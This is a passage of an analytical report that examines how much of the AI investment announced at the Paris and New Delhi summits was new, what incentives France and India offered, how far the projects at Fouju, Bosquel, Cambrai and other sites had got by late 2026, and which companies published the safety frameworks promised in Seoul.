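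In New Delhi, about 80 percent of the American investment with a stated amount for India predated the summit, even if all $15 billion from the venture capital firms Lightspeed and General Catalyst was new. Besides the investment in Neysa, an Indian cloud start-up, those two firms' commitments were the only large American sums that may have been new.

### Paris

Amazon and Microsoft announced their French plans at Choose France, an investment fair that Macron has hosted every year since 2018. The 2024 fair took place on 13 May (Fortune, 2024), nine months before the Paris AI summit.

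In *Choose France Summit*, Amazon promised more than €1.2 billion, some of it for parcel warehouses. The cloud computing part belonged to a €6 billion plan for 2017–2031, and Amazon gave that larger figure at the time, so nothing in its entry on the Paris list was new. Amazon's *AWS Fact Sheet France* traces the plan to the opening of the company's Paris cloud region in December 2017. If Amazon spent the money evenly, it had spent about half of it by the time Macron presented the total.

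Microsoft promised €4 billion at the same fair. It intended to bring up to 25,000 advanced AI chips to France by the end of 2025, expand its data centers around Paris and Marseille, and plan a new campus near Mulhouse in Alsace. Business France (2025) said the summit pledges came on top of €7 billion for AI and data centers from the 2024 fair. That is true of Microsoft's plan, but the government presented Amazon's at both the fair and the summit.

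Digital Realty's pledge is harder to date because one building, its fifth data center in Marseille (MRS5), supported announcements on three occasions in seven months. The company was already planning MRS5 in October 2024, according to Invest in Provence's *Digital Realty Celebrates a Decade of Investment and Innovation in Marseille* (2024). It presented its French building program at the AI summit in February 2025 and reaffirmed those commitments at the next Choose France fair in May. MRS5 accounted for €300 million of them.

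A year later, Fabrice Coquio, who runs Digital Realty's French business, testified under oath to a parliamentary inquiry into France's digital dependence. He said the company would invest another €5.2 billion by 2030 and had kept the promises it made to Macron at Choose France in May 2025 (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 43*, 2026). But BeBeez reports that the company committed an additional $5.5 billion, nearly the same amount, at the AI summit.

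Coquio also said the company had invested €2.5 billion in France between 1999 and 2025, so most of its money on the Paris list was still to come. Counting the whole program as new raises the new share of the American money in Paris from about half to about 70 percent.

Equinix timed the inauguration of a data center in Meudon, southwest of Paris, to the summit. The ceremony took place on 6 February 2025, four days before the summit began, and France's industry and energy minister, Marc Ferracci, attended. Equinix (2025) mentioned the summit prominently in its press release and put the cost at €350 million once the site is fully equipped. Since a building of 20,000 square meters takes a long time to plan and build, the summit could have influenced little more than the date of the ceremony.

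Prologis and Apollo's investments were the most clearly new. Prologis kept expanding its plan after the summit, announcing more than €6.4 billion for France in May 2025, including nearly €1 billion for warehouses. Its planned data center capacity had grown from 400 MW to 584 MW, but completion had moved from 2030 to 2035. Stargardter reported that Apollo described its energy investment as an initial tranche.

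Of these companies, only Amazon and Microsoft develop AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are not on the French list. The new American money in Paris therefore came from landlords and financiers, for whom a French data center is mainly a property or energy investment.

### New Delhi

Google announced its plan for an AI hub in October 2025, four months before the New Delhi summit. Microsoft followed in December with a four-year plan, which Roy calls its largest investment in Asia. Amazon's plan, also announced in December, runs to 2030.

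All three companies repeated their Indian plans at the summit, according to ERP Today's *India AI Impact Summit* (2026). Microsoft also presented its plan to invest $50 billion in the Global South. ERP Today includes the $17.5 billion for India in that sum, which leaves $32.5 billion for the other countries. Google gave more detail on its plans for subsea cables to India.

The new American announcements were smaller or had no stated price. OpenAI agreed to become the first customer of HyperVault, the data center business of Tata Consultancy Services (TCS), part of the Tata conglomerate. HyperVault would start with about 100 MW and could grow to 1 GW. Mandayam describes the deal as part of Stargate, OpenAI's data center program.

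Neither Tata nor OpenAI gave a total cost for the project. Morgan Stanley's estimates for Reliance suggest that 100 MW would cost about $700 million for the building and another $2 billion for the chips, and that a full gigawatt would cost $27 billion. The deal could become one of the largest data center projects in India. But Tata would build the data center and OpenAI would rent it, so OpenAI is better described as a customer than as an investor.

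The chip designer AMD expanded its partnership with TCS to install up to 200 MW of AI computing (Nolan, 2026, *AI investments surge in India as tech leaders convene for Delhi summit*). Nvidia's proposed venture with Larsen & Toubro would build "AI factories", Nvidia's term for large AI data centers, in Chennai and Mumbai. Nvidia also extended its partnerships with Indian venture capital firms, which should help it find start-ups that need chips.

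In most of these deals, the American company is a supplier. Much of the money for Yotta's new computing hub, for example, will presumably go to Nvidia. This is normal trade, but it means the number of American companies named at a summit is a poor measure of how much American capital is entering the country.

Anthropic, also a supplier, announced a partnership with Infosys, an Indian IT services company, to bring its Claude models to Indian businesses. It opened an office in Bengaluru on the summit's first day.

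Blackstone, an American investment firm, led a $600 million purchase of shares in Neysa, which planned to borrow another $600 million and install more than 20,000 AI chips. Four other investors took part, so Blackstone itself contributed less than $600 million.

Some press coverage made the American contribution look much larger. IANS's *From Google To Nvidia* (2026) opens with the claim that global technology giants pledged hundreds of billions of dollars for AI linked to India. The figures that follow do not support this, as the largest American pledge among them is Microsoft's $50 billion for the Global South.

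### What France offered

France's main offer was land with electricity. At the summit, the government presented 35 possible sites for data centers, and by May 2025 it had 65. Ten of these were suitable for projects of more than 250 MW, 22 for 50–250 MW and 33 for smaller ones. The list is confidential, so a company has to send its requirements to Business France, which suggests a location.

The state-owned electricity company EDF used the summit to offer its own land with grid connections, which it said would shorten projects by several years. It had identified four sites with about 2 GW of available power and was looking for two more, according to Reuters' *France's EDF identifies land for data centres* (2025).

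For the largest projects, France created a fast track to the high-voltage grid, which the energy regulator approved on 7 May 2025. It covers projects of 400 MW to 1 GW and promises a connection by 2028 or 2029. The procedure has four steps:

1. The government finds a site with willing local authorities, and the grid operator, RTE, confirms that a quick connection is possible. The government can then reserve the power temporarily.
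2. The landowner or developer assigns the land to a project, which also receives the reserved power.
3. The project's owner signs a contract with RTE and provides technical and financial guarantees. In return, RTE guarantees the capacity.
4. The owner and RTE build the data center and its connection in parallel.

The first four sites had a combined 3.1 GW, and at least three went to investors from the summit list, none of them American. Fluidstack chose Bosquel, the Emirati investors chose Fouju for their campus, and Opcore, a subsidiary of Iliad, chose a former power station at Montereau. These investors were either building new campuses or needed far more power at one location than Digital Realty or Equinix usually do.

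The financial terms were more modest. France cut the electricity tax by €10.50 per megawatt-hour for large data centers that met environmental and other conditions. It also cut grid charges by €5.70 per megawatt-hour for high-voltage customers with steady demand. Together, these cuts would save a data center that drew 100 MW all year about €14 million a year. At EDF's reference price of about €70 per megawatt-hour, that is nearly a quarter of its electricity bill before tax and grid charges. But a year's savings are only 1.4 percent of the €1 billion that Coquio said such a building costs, and the customers' equipment costs about four times as much as the building.

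The tax break did not come from the summit either. France introduced it in 2018 and increased it in the 2026 budget, as Lahaye (2026) explains in *Who really benefits from the data center boom in France?*.

Parliament did not pass a law to speed up permits until April 2026. The law allows data centers to become "projects of major national interest". Business France described this status as a way for the central government to issue planning permission with local consent, speed up grid connections and grant exemptions from rules on protected species. Lahaye more critically calls it permission to bypass environmental and planning law.

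American companies had a particular reason to follow the bill. Morgan Lewis' *France Attracts Major Data Center Investment* (2025) warned that the status might be open only to operators from countries with data protection equivalent to the EU's. Under the US Cloud Act of 2018, American authorities can demand data that American companies store abroad.

### What India offered

India's main offer to foreign technology companies was a 21-year tax exemption. The government proposed it in the budget of 1 February 2026, two weeks before the summit, and International Tax Review's *Rewiring digital nexus* confirms it became law in the Finance Act 2026.

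The exemption addressed a worry about a common tax rule, under which a foreign company becomes taxable in a country once it does enough business there. Google, Microsoft and Amazon had long feared that using data centers in India would make them taxable there, according to Business Today's *Budget 2026* (2026). A company could then owe Indian tax on services it sold to customers elsewhere, merely because some of the computing took place in India.

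If an American cloud company serves a German bank from a data center in Hyderabad, the new law exempts that income from Indian tax until March 2047. The Indian company that operates the data center still pays tax on its own profit.

Press Information Bureau's *Budget 2026–27 Sets the Stage for India as a Global Hub* (2026) sets out the main conditions:

- The Indian government must formally approve the foreign company.
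- The company must buy its data center services from an Indian company.
- India's technology ministry must approve the data center.
- The foreign company must sell to customers in India through an Indian reseller, which pays tax in the normal way.

The foreign company also must not own or operate the physical infrastructure, according to Taxmann's *Finance Bill 2026* (2026). This suits Indian companies that rent out data centers, such as Adani, Reliance and Tata, but an American company can still have its own Indian subsidiary run the data center instead of renting from them. For such subsidiaries, the government proposed a "safe harbor" under which the tax authorities accept a reported profit of 15 percent on costs without a detailed check. A subsidiary with costs of $100 million would declare a profit of $15 million and pay Indian tax on that.

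This offer was probably worth much more to the hyperscalers than France's electricity discounts. It removed an uncertain tax bill that could have grown with their worldwide sales, and it did so for longer than most data center equipment lasts. It was less useful to a company that mainly wanted to serve Indian customers, since India still taxed that business.

### What each side gained from a summit date

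A pledge at a summit gives the host something to show other investors. In the speech published by Vie publique, Macron called the €109 billion a "great message of pride" and said the summit had "confirmed" the investments. "Confirmed" was more accurate than "announced" because it also covered restated pledges. Business France later cited the total as proof that France's talent and energy make it attractive.

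The French government then counted some of the pledges again. It reported €40.8 billion of investments at the May 2025 Choose France fair, and acknowledged that €20.8 billion of this came from three projects that fulfilled promises from the AI summit. The three were evidently Brookfield's first large site (€10 billion), the first phase of the Emirati campus (€8.5 billion) and Digital Realty's two projects (€2.3 billion). A year later, Business France gave a total of €88 billion for all the fairs since 2018, which matches the sum of the yearly totals, including the full €40.8 billion. Adding the €88 billion to the summit's €109 billion would therefore count at least €20.8 billion twice.

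The direct economic return to a host can be small by comparison. Coquio said that Digital Realty had created 150 permanent jobs in Marseille in ten years, or about 600 with contractors. The company has about €500 million in revenue in France. It pays nearly €4 million a year in corporate tax, and its local taxes are about €9 million in 2026. If its data centers used 60 percent of their 250 MW and all qualified for the electricity tax cut, the cut would be worth about €14 million a year, slightly more than the company's corporate and local taxes combined. Customers would probably get much of that through lower electricity charges.

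Coquio answered that a data center, like an airport, is valuable mostly because of the businesses that use it. Cyrielle Chatelain, the member of parliament leading the questioning, objected that people can use a data center in Marseille without coming to the city. Ophélie Coelho, a researcher quoted by Lahaye, argues that the French policy serves the interests of the big American technology companies. About half of Digital Realty's customers in France are from outside Europe.

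Restating a pledge requires almost nothing of a company and gives it a second round of publicity. A summit also brings together officials whose decisions affect the company's projects. The mayor of Meudon and the prefect, who represents the central government locally, attended the opening of Equinix's data center, where the company signed an agreement to heat nearby buildings with the center's waste heat. Local benefits like this can make the next permit easier to obtain. Choose France offers similar access on a larger scale, with nearly 400 meetings a year between business leaders and Macron, ministers or other officials.

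Good relations are especially useful where officials have discretion. France chooses which sites to show an investor, and India decides which foreign companies and data centers qualify for its tax exemption. Neither government's published terms require an announcement at a summit, and Microsoft and Amazon could presumably have obtained the same treatment without one. Still, a company waiting for a ministry's approval has little reason to refuse when the same ministry asks it to repeat a pledge.

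### Other explanations for the dates

Ordinary business planning explains most of the large plans better than the summits do. Amazon's French program was more than seven years old when Macron presented it. Coquio told the inquiry that Digital Realty builds where its customers need it to, and chose Marseille in 2014 because of changes in subsea cables. He did not consider electricity supply a problem in France, but said grid connections were a bottleneck. A government can therefore influence where and how fast such a company builds, even if customers decide whether it builds.

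Fast-growing demand in India also gave Anthropic and OpenAI good reasons to expand there without a summit. Anthropic's annualized revenue in India had doubled since October 2025, making the country its second-largest market, and OpenAI had 100 million weekly users there. Anthropic had already appointed a managing director for its Bengaluru office, so the summit probably affected little beyond the date of the announcement.

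India's budget is a weaker explanation for the largest pledges. Bloomberg Government's *India Budget Paved Way for Tech Investment with Tax Certainty* presents the tax exemption as part of India's effort to become a hub for AI infrastructure, and the exemption may well encourage future projects. But Google, Microsoft and Amazon made their pledges two to four months before the budget. They may have expected some relief because the problem was old, or their pledges may have helped persuade the government to grant it. The exemption could have influenced the February deals more directly, although companies had probably been negotiating them for some time.

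Trade policy may also have influenced the timing. The United States and India were close to an agreement on lower tariffs, and during the summit they signed Pax Silica, an American-led initiative to secure the supply chain for chips and related technologies. Companies such as AMD and Nvidia benefit from good relations between the two countries because the US government controls exports of advanced chips. Their announcements would have pleased both governments, but the timing does not show that either government asked for them.

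A summit can bring both sides of a nearly finished deal to the same city as the world's press, which gives them an obvious practical reason to announce it then. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sundar Pichai of Google were all in New Delhi the week of the summit, as were the heads of India's largest companies and more than 20 national leaders.

The companies that timed very large pledges to the summits were mostly not American: Adani and Reliance in New Delhi, and the Emirati investors and Fluidstack in Paris. These investors depended more on the host government than the big US companies did, either because most of their business was in the country or because they needed the state to find them a site and a gigawatt of power. Amazon, Microsoft and Google had large cloud businesses to expand, and the summits gave them another chance to mention plans they had already made.

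## How much of what was announced has been built?

By late 2026, companies had built very little of what they announced in Paris, and none of the gigawatt-scale campuses is due to open before the end of 2027. The Emirati-backed campus at Fouju is the furthest along. Its developers obtained a building permit in August 2026 and have begun work on a first phase. Fluidstack abandoned its €10 billion project, and Brookfield was still preparing at least one of its two main sites. India's largest plans were less than ten months old in early December. Their first clear deadline is the end of that month, for 120 MW from Reliance.

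### From a pledge to a working data center

Between a pledge and a working data center, a developer has to take six main steps:

1. It finds a site and buys, leases or reserves the land.
2. It signs an agreement with the grid operator for a certain amount of power by a certain date.
3. It obtains permits. For a large French project, these can include a zoning change, environmental permits and a building permit.
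4. It raises the money, which is easier if customers have already signed up.
5. It builds the halls, the substation and the cooling systems.
6. It installs the chips and starts serving customers.

The steps often overlap. Fouju's developers, for example, hired a substation contractor before they had a building permit. But quitting becomes much more expensive toward the end. Land options and studies cost little compared with chips, so a company that has taken only the first two or three steps can quit without losing much.

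The table shows the progress of the largest French projects as of autumn 2026. Dunkirk's capacity is SoftBank's 3.1 GW total minus the capacity of the other two sites.

| Site | Developer | Capacity | Progress | Target date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fouju | MGX, Bpifrance, Mistral, Nvidia | 1.4 GW | Early work on first phase | Early 2028 (first phase) |
| Cambrai | Brookfield (Data4) | up to 1 GW | Site chosen | Late 2027 or early 2028 (first phase) |
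| Escaudain | Brookfield (Data4) | 700 MW | Site chosen, studies until mid-2027 | None given |
| Montereau | OpCore (Iliad and InfraVia) | several hundred MW | Exclusive talks on the site | None given |
| Bosquel | SoftBank and Sesterce | 1 GW | New developer chosen in June 2026 | Late 2029 to mid-2030 |
| Bouchain | SoftBank | 400 MW | Preferred bidder | Late 2029 to mid-2030 |
| Dunkirk | SoftBank | about 1.7 GW | Site identified | Late 2029 to mid-2030 |

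### The government's count in January 2026

On 30 January 2026, Anne Le Hénanff, the French minister for AI and digital affairs, brought data center developers together at the finance ministry. Her ministry's press release, *Rencontres des Centres de données* (2026), listed 63 suitable sites and said developers had secured 26 of them. The number of sites had barely changed since May 2025, when it was 65.

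Developers were looking for 28.6 GW of power. They had both a site and a commitment to connect it to the grid for 5.8 GW, about a fifth of the total. The 5.8 GW figure is the most informative in the release because it covers the first two steps and measures capacity. Doan and colleagues had estimated that France needed 5–6 GW by 2028, so the secured projects would meet that need if developers finished them all, though probably not by 2028.

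The release also reported that "more than 75 percent" of 13 project sponsors, or at least ten, had secured a site or were in the process of securing one. The sponsors had announced projects at the Paris summit, at Choose France or at a separate French edition of the fair. The percentage is a weak measure of progress. A sponsor with a €400 million plan counts as much as one with a €50 billion plan, and a company that needs several sites could apparently qualify with one. Being "in the process" could mean anything from early talks to a nearly signed lease, and even a secured site is only the first of the six steps.

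A single withdrawal could also change the percentage noticeably. Fluidstack pulled out about two months later. If it was one of exactly ten sponsors that qualified, its departure alone would have cut the share to nine of 13, or 69 percent.

### Fluidstack leaves Bosquel

Local authorities had selected Fluidstack to build a 1 GW data center at Bosquel, in the Somme department. In March 2026, Bloomberg reported that the company no longer planned to build it. The Energy Mag attributes the decision to Fluidstack's success in the United States, where it had agreed to build $50 billion of data centers for Anthropic in New York and Texas. The company was also working with Cipher Digital and TeraWulf on American sites backed by Google.

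The French project was very large for Fluidstack. The first phase at Bosquel was to cost about $11 billion, while the company was reportedly discussing a fundraising round that would value it at about $7 billion. Developers often build with outside money, but lenders want to see customers with long contracts. Fluidstack had such a customer in America. The Energy Mag lists the difficulty of securing long contracts and access to power among Europe's main bottlenecks. Power was probably not the main obstacle at Bosquel, since RTE had made it a priority site for a fast connection.

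The authorities reopened the site to other bidders and by early June had chosen a joint venture between SoftBank, the majority owner, and Sesterce. In its press release (StorageNewsletter, *Choose France Summit 2026*, 2026), the venture promises another 1 GW campus, with 400 long-term jobs and a €10 million fund to promote AI in local schools and businesses. Sesterce had pledged only €400 million at the Paris summit, so SoftBank will presumably provide most of the capital.

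France therefore kept the project after losing an investor, because the most valuable part was a site with a fast grid connection. But the delay is considerable. Fluidstack had promised a first phase in 2026, and Macron now expects SoftBank to finish its northern sites between late 2029 and mid-2030.

### The campus at Fouju

MGX, Bpifrance, Mistral and Nvidia are developing the Fouju site through a joint venture called Campus AI. CNDP (2026), a report on the project's public consultation, describes about a dozen data centers and a training center on roughly 70 hectares, next to two high-voltage lines. The dates below come mainly from *Calendrier du projet Campus IA* (2026), a timeline from the local association of municipalities, Brie des Rivières et Châteaux.

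| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 6 February 2025 | France and the UAE announce their AI partnership |
| 13 October – 23 November 2025 | Public consultation |
| 26 January 2026 | Fast-track grid contract with RTE |
| 30 April – 30 May 2026 | Public inquiry |
| 1 June 2026 | Mistral reserves up to 200 MW |
| 2 June 2026 | Eiffage announces its contract for the substation |
| 23 July 2026 | Approval of the zoning change |
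| 29 July 2026 | Environmental permits |
| 28 August 2026 | Building permit for the first phase |
| September 2026 | Start of work |
| Early 2028 | Delivery of the first phase |

This was fast by French standards. The developers had a building permit less than 19 months after the first announcement, while Doan and colleagues had estimated that a data center usually takes five years or more to build.

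On 1 June, the government's official press kit for the investment fair, Choose France's *9e édition du Sommet* (2026), described the campus as "currently under construction". The developers did not get their environmental permits until eight weeks later, or their building permit until twelve weeks later.

Even the work that began in September may be mostly preparation. Archaeologists are due to excavate 15 hectares of the site until the end of 2026, and a heading in the local timeline puts the first-phase works in 2027–2028. The Indian news site CG Khabar reports that construction began in August.

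The building permit covers three data centers, about a quarter of the planned total, along with a training center and technical buildings. In 2025 the government valued the first phase at €8.5 billion, 17 percent of the €50 billion. The largest contract announced so far went to the French construction group Eiffage for the substation, roads and shared buildings. Eiffage's *Campus AI* (2026) puts its value at more than €120 million, about a quarter of 1 percent of the €50 billion.

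The planned capacity has risen from 1 GW to 1.4 GW, but the estimated cost is still €50 billion, apparently because nobody revised it when the plan grew. The estimated cost per gigawatt has therefore fallen from €50 billion to about €36 billion.

Campus AI's first customer, Mistral, is also one of its partners. Mistral has reserved 200 MW, only about a seventh of the planned capacity. The reservation shows that Mistral wants the computing power, but it is weaker evidence of outside demand than a contract with an unrelated company would be.

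### Opposition in Fouju

Fouju has about 650 inhabitants and an annual budget of €650,000. According to *France's data centre ambitions bump up against rural fears*, an AFP report in TerraDaily, the village expects the campus to bring in millions of euros a year. The mayor, Jonathan Wochenmayer, could spend it on pavements, the school or help for people at home. He argues that the site is 2.8 km from the village and that other uses of the land would have brought more traffic. The developers promise 300 to 500 jobs.

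The regional environmental authority, which gives official opinions on large projects, called the scale of the campus "extraordinary". It estimated that the 11 main buildings, each 20 meters high, would use about 850 MW. This is well below the 1.4 GW that Eiffage's substation can deliver, so the developers have probably allowed for spare capacity or later growth.

FNE 77, a local environmental group, worries most about pollution from the 613 backup generators, which need regular testing. It also fears that the 680 cooling units could heat the surrounding area in summer and release PFAS, or "forever chemicals". Its leader, Jean-François Dupont, says the group accepts that France needs data centers, "but not monsters like this one". The mayor acknowledges that there is no plan to reuse all of the waste heat.

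The developers consulted residents at public meetings and workshops in the autumn of 2025, and also met shoppers at a nearby Leclerc hypermarket. Opposition still grew. About 100 people attended a protest picnic in late May 2026. According to CG Khabar, more than 76,000 people had signed a petition against the campus by mid-November. That is over 100 times the village's population, so most of the signatories must live elsewhere, and many may object to AI or to large data centers in general.

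Lawsuits are a more direct threat than the petition. Blot notes in *Réduire l'empreinte environnementale et climatique d'un méga centre de données* that opponents had filed six legal challenges by 23 October. In a separate case in southeastern France, Soumillon (2026) reports in *Data center IA Valence* that the administrative court in Grenoble suspended the building permit for an AI data center at Alixan, near Valence, in July 2026 because it lacked an environmental impact study. According to the ruling (Tribunal administratif de Grenoble), a judge must suspend a permit on request if a required impact study is missing.

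Fouju's opponents probably can't use the same argument, because the project went through an environmental review and a public inquiry. They will have to show that the studies were inadequate or that the authorities made some other legal error, which is harder. But a lawsuit can hurt the project even if it fails, since lenders may hesitate to finance the later phases while the permits are in dispute.

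### Brookfield's sites at Cambrai and Escaudain

Brookfield is building its French campuses through Data4, which it bought in 2023. The larger one is at Cambrai in northern France, in a logistics zone on a former air base. DC Byte, a market research firm, expected work there to begin by early 2026 and the first phase to open in late 2027 or early 2028. Data Center Map's undated entry, *DATA4 Cambrai*, still lists the campus as "planned", so it is unclear whether work began on time.

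Escaudain, also in the north, is at an earlier stage. The local authority chose Data4 in late 2025 to redevelop 33 hectares of a former Usinor steelworks. After six months of feasibility studies, Data4 (2026) confirmed on 12 June that it would invest €5 billion in four data centers with a total of 700 MW. Further studies and preliminary works were to take another 12 months. Data4 promised 2,400 permanent jobs, but the government's press kit describes these as indirect jobs, meaning mostly jobs at other companies.

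At the June 2026 investment fair, Brookfield raised its French pledge from €20 billion to €30 billion, to be split between Cambrai and Escaudain. This is hard to reconcile with Data4's figures. If Escaudain costs €5 billion, the other €25 billion would have to go to Cambrai. Yet Data4 plans to spend only a little over €20 billion in all of Europe by 2030, including Escaudain.

Chips could again explain the difference. Escaudain's €5 billion comes to about €7 billion per gigawatt, a typical price for a data center without chips. Cambrai's €25 billion for up to 1 gigawatt would have to include a lot of computing equipment, which Brookfield could finance separately from Data4. Some of the money could also be for power generation, as in Brookfield's original plan, or for spending after 2030.

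### New and repeated money at Choose France 2026

Macron announced €93 billion of investments at the Choose France fair on 1 June 2026, more than at the fair's eight previous editions combined. There were 71 announcements, but SoftBank accounted for nearly half of the money. It promised up to €75 billion for 5 GW of data centers, and the government's total includes only the first €45 billion, for 3.1 GW in northern France.

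The table lists the AI infrastructure projects in the official press kit. For Brookfield, it includes only the €10 billion that the company added to its earlier pledge.

| Investor | Sum (€ billion) | Project | New or repeated? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SoftBank | 45 | 3.1 GW in northern France | New, but Bosquel replaces Fluidstack's project |
| Brookfield | 10 | Cambrai and Escaudain | Addition to the €20 billion from the Paris summit |
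| Nebius | 8 | 240 MW in a former tire factory at Béthune | New |
| MGX and Bpifrance | 7.5 | Second campus, site not yet chosen | Extension of the Fouju partnership |
| Verne and Ardian | up to 5 | 500 MW near Paris | New |
| Phoenix Group | 0.1 | 18 MW near Lyon | New |
| **Total** | **75.6** | | |

The government seems to have avoided double counting in Brookfield's case. If it had counted Brookfield's full €30 billion, these six items would come to €95.6 billion, more than the total for all 71 announcements. Another €2.9 billion came from technology companies such as Salesforce, which leaves about €14.5 billion for everything else. Amazon's €15 billion French plan is larger than that, and Amazon had already announced it in early May, according to Nachez in *Choose France 2026*, so the government probably counted only part of it.

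Most of the money was therefore new, unlike at the 2025 fair, where half had come from three projects already announced at the Paris summit. Adding the €93 billion to the summit's €109 billion gives €202 billion, but that total is misleading because it includes Fluidstack's lapsed €10 billion and about €17 billion for purposes other than AI infrastructure. Without those, the two events produced about €175 billion in pledges.

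Nachez treats SoftBank's €45 billion as a firm contractual commitment and most of the other new pledges as upper limits. Macron (2026), in *Déclaration du Président de la République en présence de Masayoshi Son*, likewise called the first three gigawatts "sure and firm" and said that France announces investments only when they are certain. He also said that he had met Son in early April and challenged him to have a deal ready by 1 June. That left very little time to prepare data centers at three sites.

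Other official statements are more cautious. EDF, which owns the former power station at Bouchain, named SoftBank only as its "preferred bidder" for a 400 MW data center there, which normally means the parties still have to agree a contract. Business France's *“Choose France” 2026* reports that SoftBank "plans to invest" up to €75 billion. The press kit gives 2031 as the deadline for the northern sites, possibly a year or more later than Macron's target.

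SoftBank's €45 billion for 3.1 GW comes to about €14.5 billion per gigawatt, which is too little to fill the buildings with advanced chips. Doan and colleagues estimated €40–50 billion per gigawatt, so a complete 3.1 GW would cost €124–155 billion. Customers would presumably have to pay for most of the equipment, and SoftBank did not name any customers in its announcement.

Macron's claim that the €87 billion of investments from the earlier fairs had been "confirmed, delivered" was less defensible. That figure includes the money for Fouju's first phase, which had no building permit on the day he spoke.

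EDF's site at Montereau shows that even a well-prepared project can move slowly. OpCore, a joint venture between Iliad and the investment firm InfraVia, entered exclusive negotiations to build a data center there for about €4 billion. The site has a fast-track connection, but OpCore still had to negotiate for the land.

### India's first deadlines

India's summit took place a year after France's, so the fairer comparison is with the French projects at the same age. In late November 2025, nine and a half months after the Paris summit, Fouju had just completed its public consultation and had no grid contract or permits. Reliance was further along at the time of the Delhi summit, since Ambani said in February 2026 that construction at Jamnagar had already begun.

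If Reliance brings its first 120 MW online by the end of December, it will be well ahead of any of the gigawatt projects announced in Paris. But "online" could mean that the building is finished and has electricity, or that it is also full of working chips, which would be a greater achievement.

Meta's lease at Jamnagar should make financing easier, but it does not show that the first stage is finished, because the companies described a data center that Reliance had yet to build.

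Adani's expansion is harder to judge because it has no deadline for a first stage. The group could build very little for several years without breaking a promise. Google's plan for Visakhapatnam is shorter, at five years, and a delay there would also affect Adani's pledge.

The Tata–OpenAI project had a customer from the start, whereas Fluidstack evidently could not secure one at Bosquel. The latest of these announcements dates from June, and none of them shows how much capacity was running in India by December 2026.

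### What could still stop the projects?

Electricity supply will probably limit the French total more than it limits any single project. Macron points out that France exports more than 90 terawatt-hours a year. The 5.8 GW that developers had secured by January would use about 51 terawatt-hours a year at full capacity, which those exports could cover. The full 28.6 GW would use about 250. France would have to build many more power stations or leave most of the developers without the power they want.

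Connections also take time. In January 2026, the government said the five fast-track sites could receive more than 700 MW each within three to four years. That means 2029 or 2030, a year later than originally promised. Fouju has a signed contract, and its first buildings are due to open sooner, but projects that join the queue now will wait longer.

Local resistance is becoming more organized. Celnik (2026), in *Tout le monde déteste les data centers (et l'IA)*, traces the protests to the United States and counts 80 data center projects in France, which would together use as much electricity as 18 nuclear reactors produce. In early November, more than 100 organizations called for a moratorium on large data centers in Europe, according to Euronews' *En Europe, plus de 100 organisations réclament un moratoire* (2026). Hiver (2026), in *«On n'en veut pas»*, reports that local campaigns in France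 are starting to coordinate nationally. This could help villages such as Fouju share lawyers and arguments, which would slow approval of later projects.

Financing became a greater concern in the autumn of 2026. AI shares fell sharply, and the Nasdaq stock index lost 5.5 percent on 5 November, according to The Next Web. Reuters reported that later that month the Bank of England warned that borrowing for AI was adding to risks in the financial system and called the financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". Some of Fouju's opponents also fear that AI is a bubble.

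Fouju is a fairly clear example of circular financing. Nvidia is a partner in the campus and a shareholder in Mistral, which is the campus's first customer and will probably fill its space with Nvidia's chips. This arrangement helps everyone involved if demand for AI keeps growing, but Nvidia, the campus and Mistral could all run into trouble at once if demand falls.

SoftBank's French sites face a different financial risk. The company is also one of the main backers of Stargate, so if money became scarce, it would have to choose between its American and French data centers. Fluidstack made a similar choice in favor of the United States while money was still plentiful.

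The French presidential election in spring 2027 matters most for projects that still depend on political support. Macron, who cannot run again, negotiated personally with the Emirati president and with Son. A new president could not easily cancel Fouju's grid contract or building permit. The second MGX campus and SoftBank's last 1.9 GW are at greater risk because the government would still have to help find and approve their sites. Data4's studies at Escaudain should end around June 2027, a few weeks after the new president takes office.

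## What did companies promise on safety at Paris and Delhi?

Companies made no new promises at either summit about when they would hold back a dangerous model. In Seoul, they had promised to publish safety frameworks by the Paris summit, and twelve of the 20 signers had published one by December 2025. Mistral was not among the twelve. The new company initiatives in Paris concerned child abuse material, the environment and AI in the public interest, and the New Delhi commitments concerned usage data and languages. Companies again made promises about frontier risks in November 2026, in the Paris Call, which Macron sponsored outside the summit series. Mistral signed it, but no Indian company did.

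### Who met the Seoul deadline?

The companies that signed in Seoul were to release their frameworks and risk thresholds before the Paris summit, according to the UK government. Sixteen companies signed at first, and the Montreal AI Ethics Institute later counted 20, including Nvidia.

METR counted twelve published frameworks in its December 2025 survey. Its running list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, includes Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI and xAI. Nvidia is the twelfth. All twelve are signers, so 60 percent of signers had published a framework ten months after the deadline.

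The share of companies that delivered on time was probably no higher than that, and xAI had only a draft in February 2025. Still, the deadline seems to have had some effect, because Meta, Microsoft and Amazon all published their frameworks that month.

Ten of the twelve were among the original 16 signers. The other six original signers were IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.ai.

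Some of the six could argue that they had no frontier model to assess, but that argument is weaker for Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai), which compete to build the best open-weight models. A framework is especially useful for open-weight models because companies have to test them for dangerous abilities before release. A company can switch off a closed model if it discovers a dangerous ability later, but it can't recall weights that people have already downloaded.

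METR's list is not conclusive, because METR could have missed a company's policy or not counted it. But the Seoul commitments were meant to let outsiders see how each company handles severe risks, and a policy that a specialist survey can't find does little to help them. France's national champion therefore seems to have missed the safety deadline set for the Paris summit.

### What companies offered in Paris

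Three initiatives with company backing came out of the Paris summit:

- **ROOST** (Robust Open Online Safety Tools) is a nonprofit that gives websites free, open-source software for finding, reviewing and reporting child sexual abuse material. Its backers include Google, OpenAI, Discord and Roblox.
- **The Coalition for Sustainable AI** addresses the environmental effects of AI. The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025) describes it as uniting leading companies in the sector. The summit also set up an observatory, led by the International Energy Agency, to track AI's energy use.
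- **Current AI** is a foundation for AI in the public interest, which supports open data and tools. The French government, charitable foundations and companies including Google and Salesforce promised it an initial $400 million. It addresses the risk that a few companies will control the technology.

These match the wider agenda of the Paris summit. Ranjan, Bhandari and Bhatt (2026), in *From Safety to Impact*, write that Paris added the public interest, sustainability and access to infrastructure to the earlier summits' concerns.

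ROOST comes closest to a safety promise in the ordinary sense. It deals with a serious harm that is already happening, and anyone can check whether the software exists and works. It helps websites police what users upload, but it doesn't require AI companies to test their own models or limit what those models can do. None of the three initiatives concerned the dangers that the Seoul commitments covered, such as a model that helps someone build a biological weapon.

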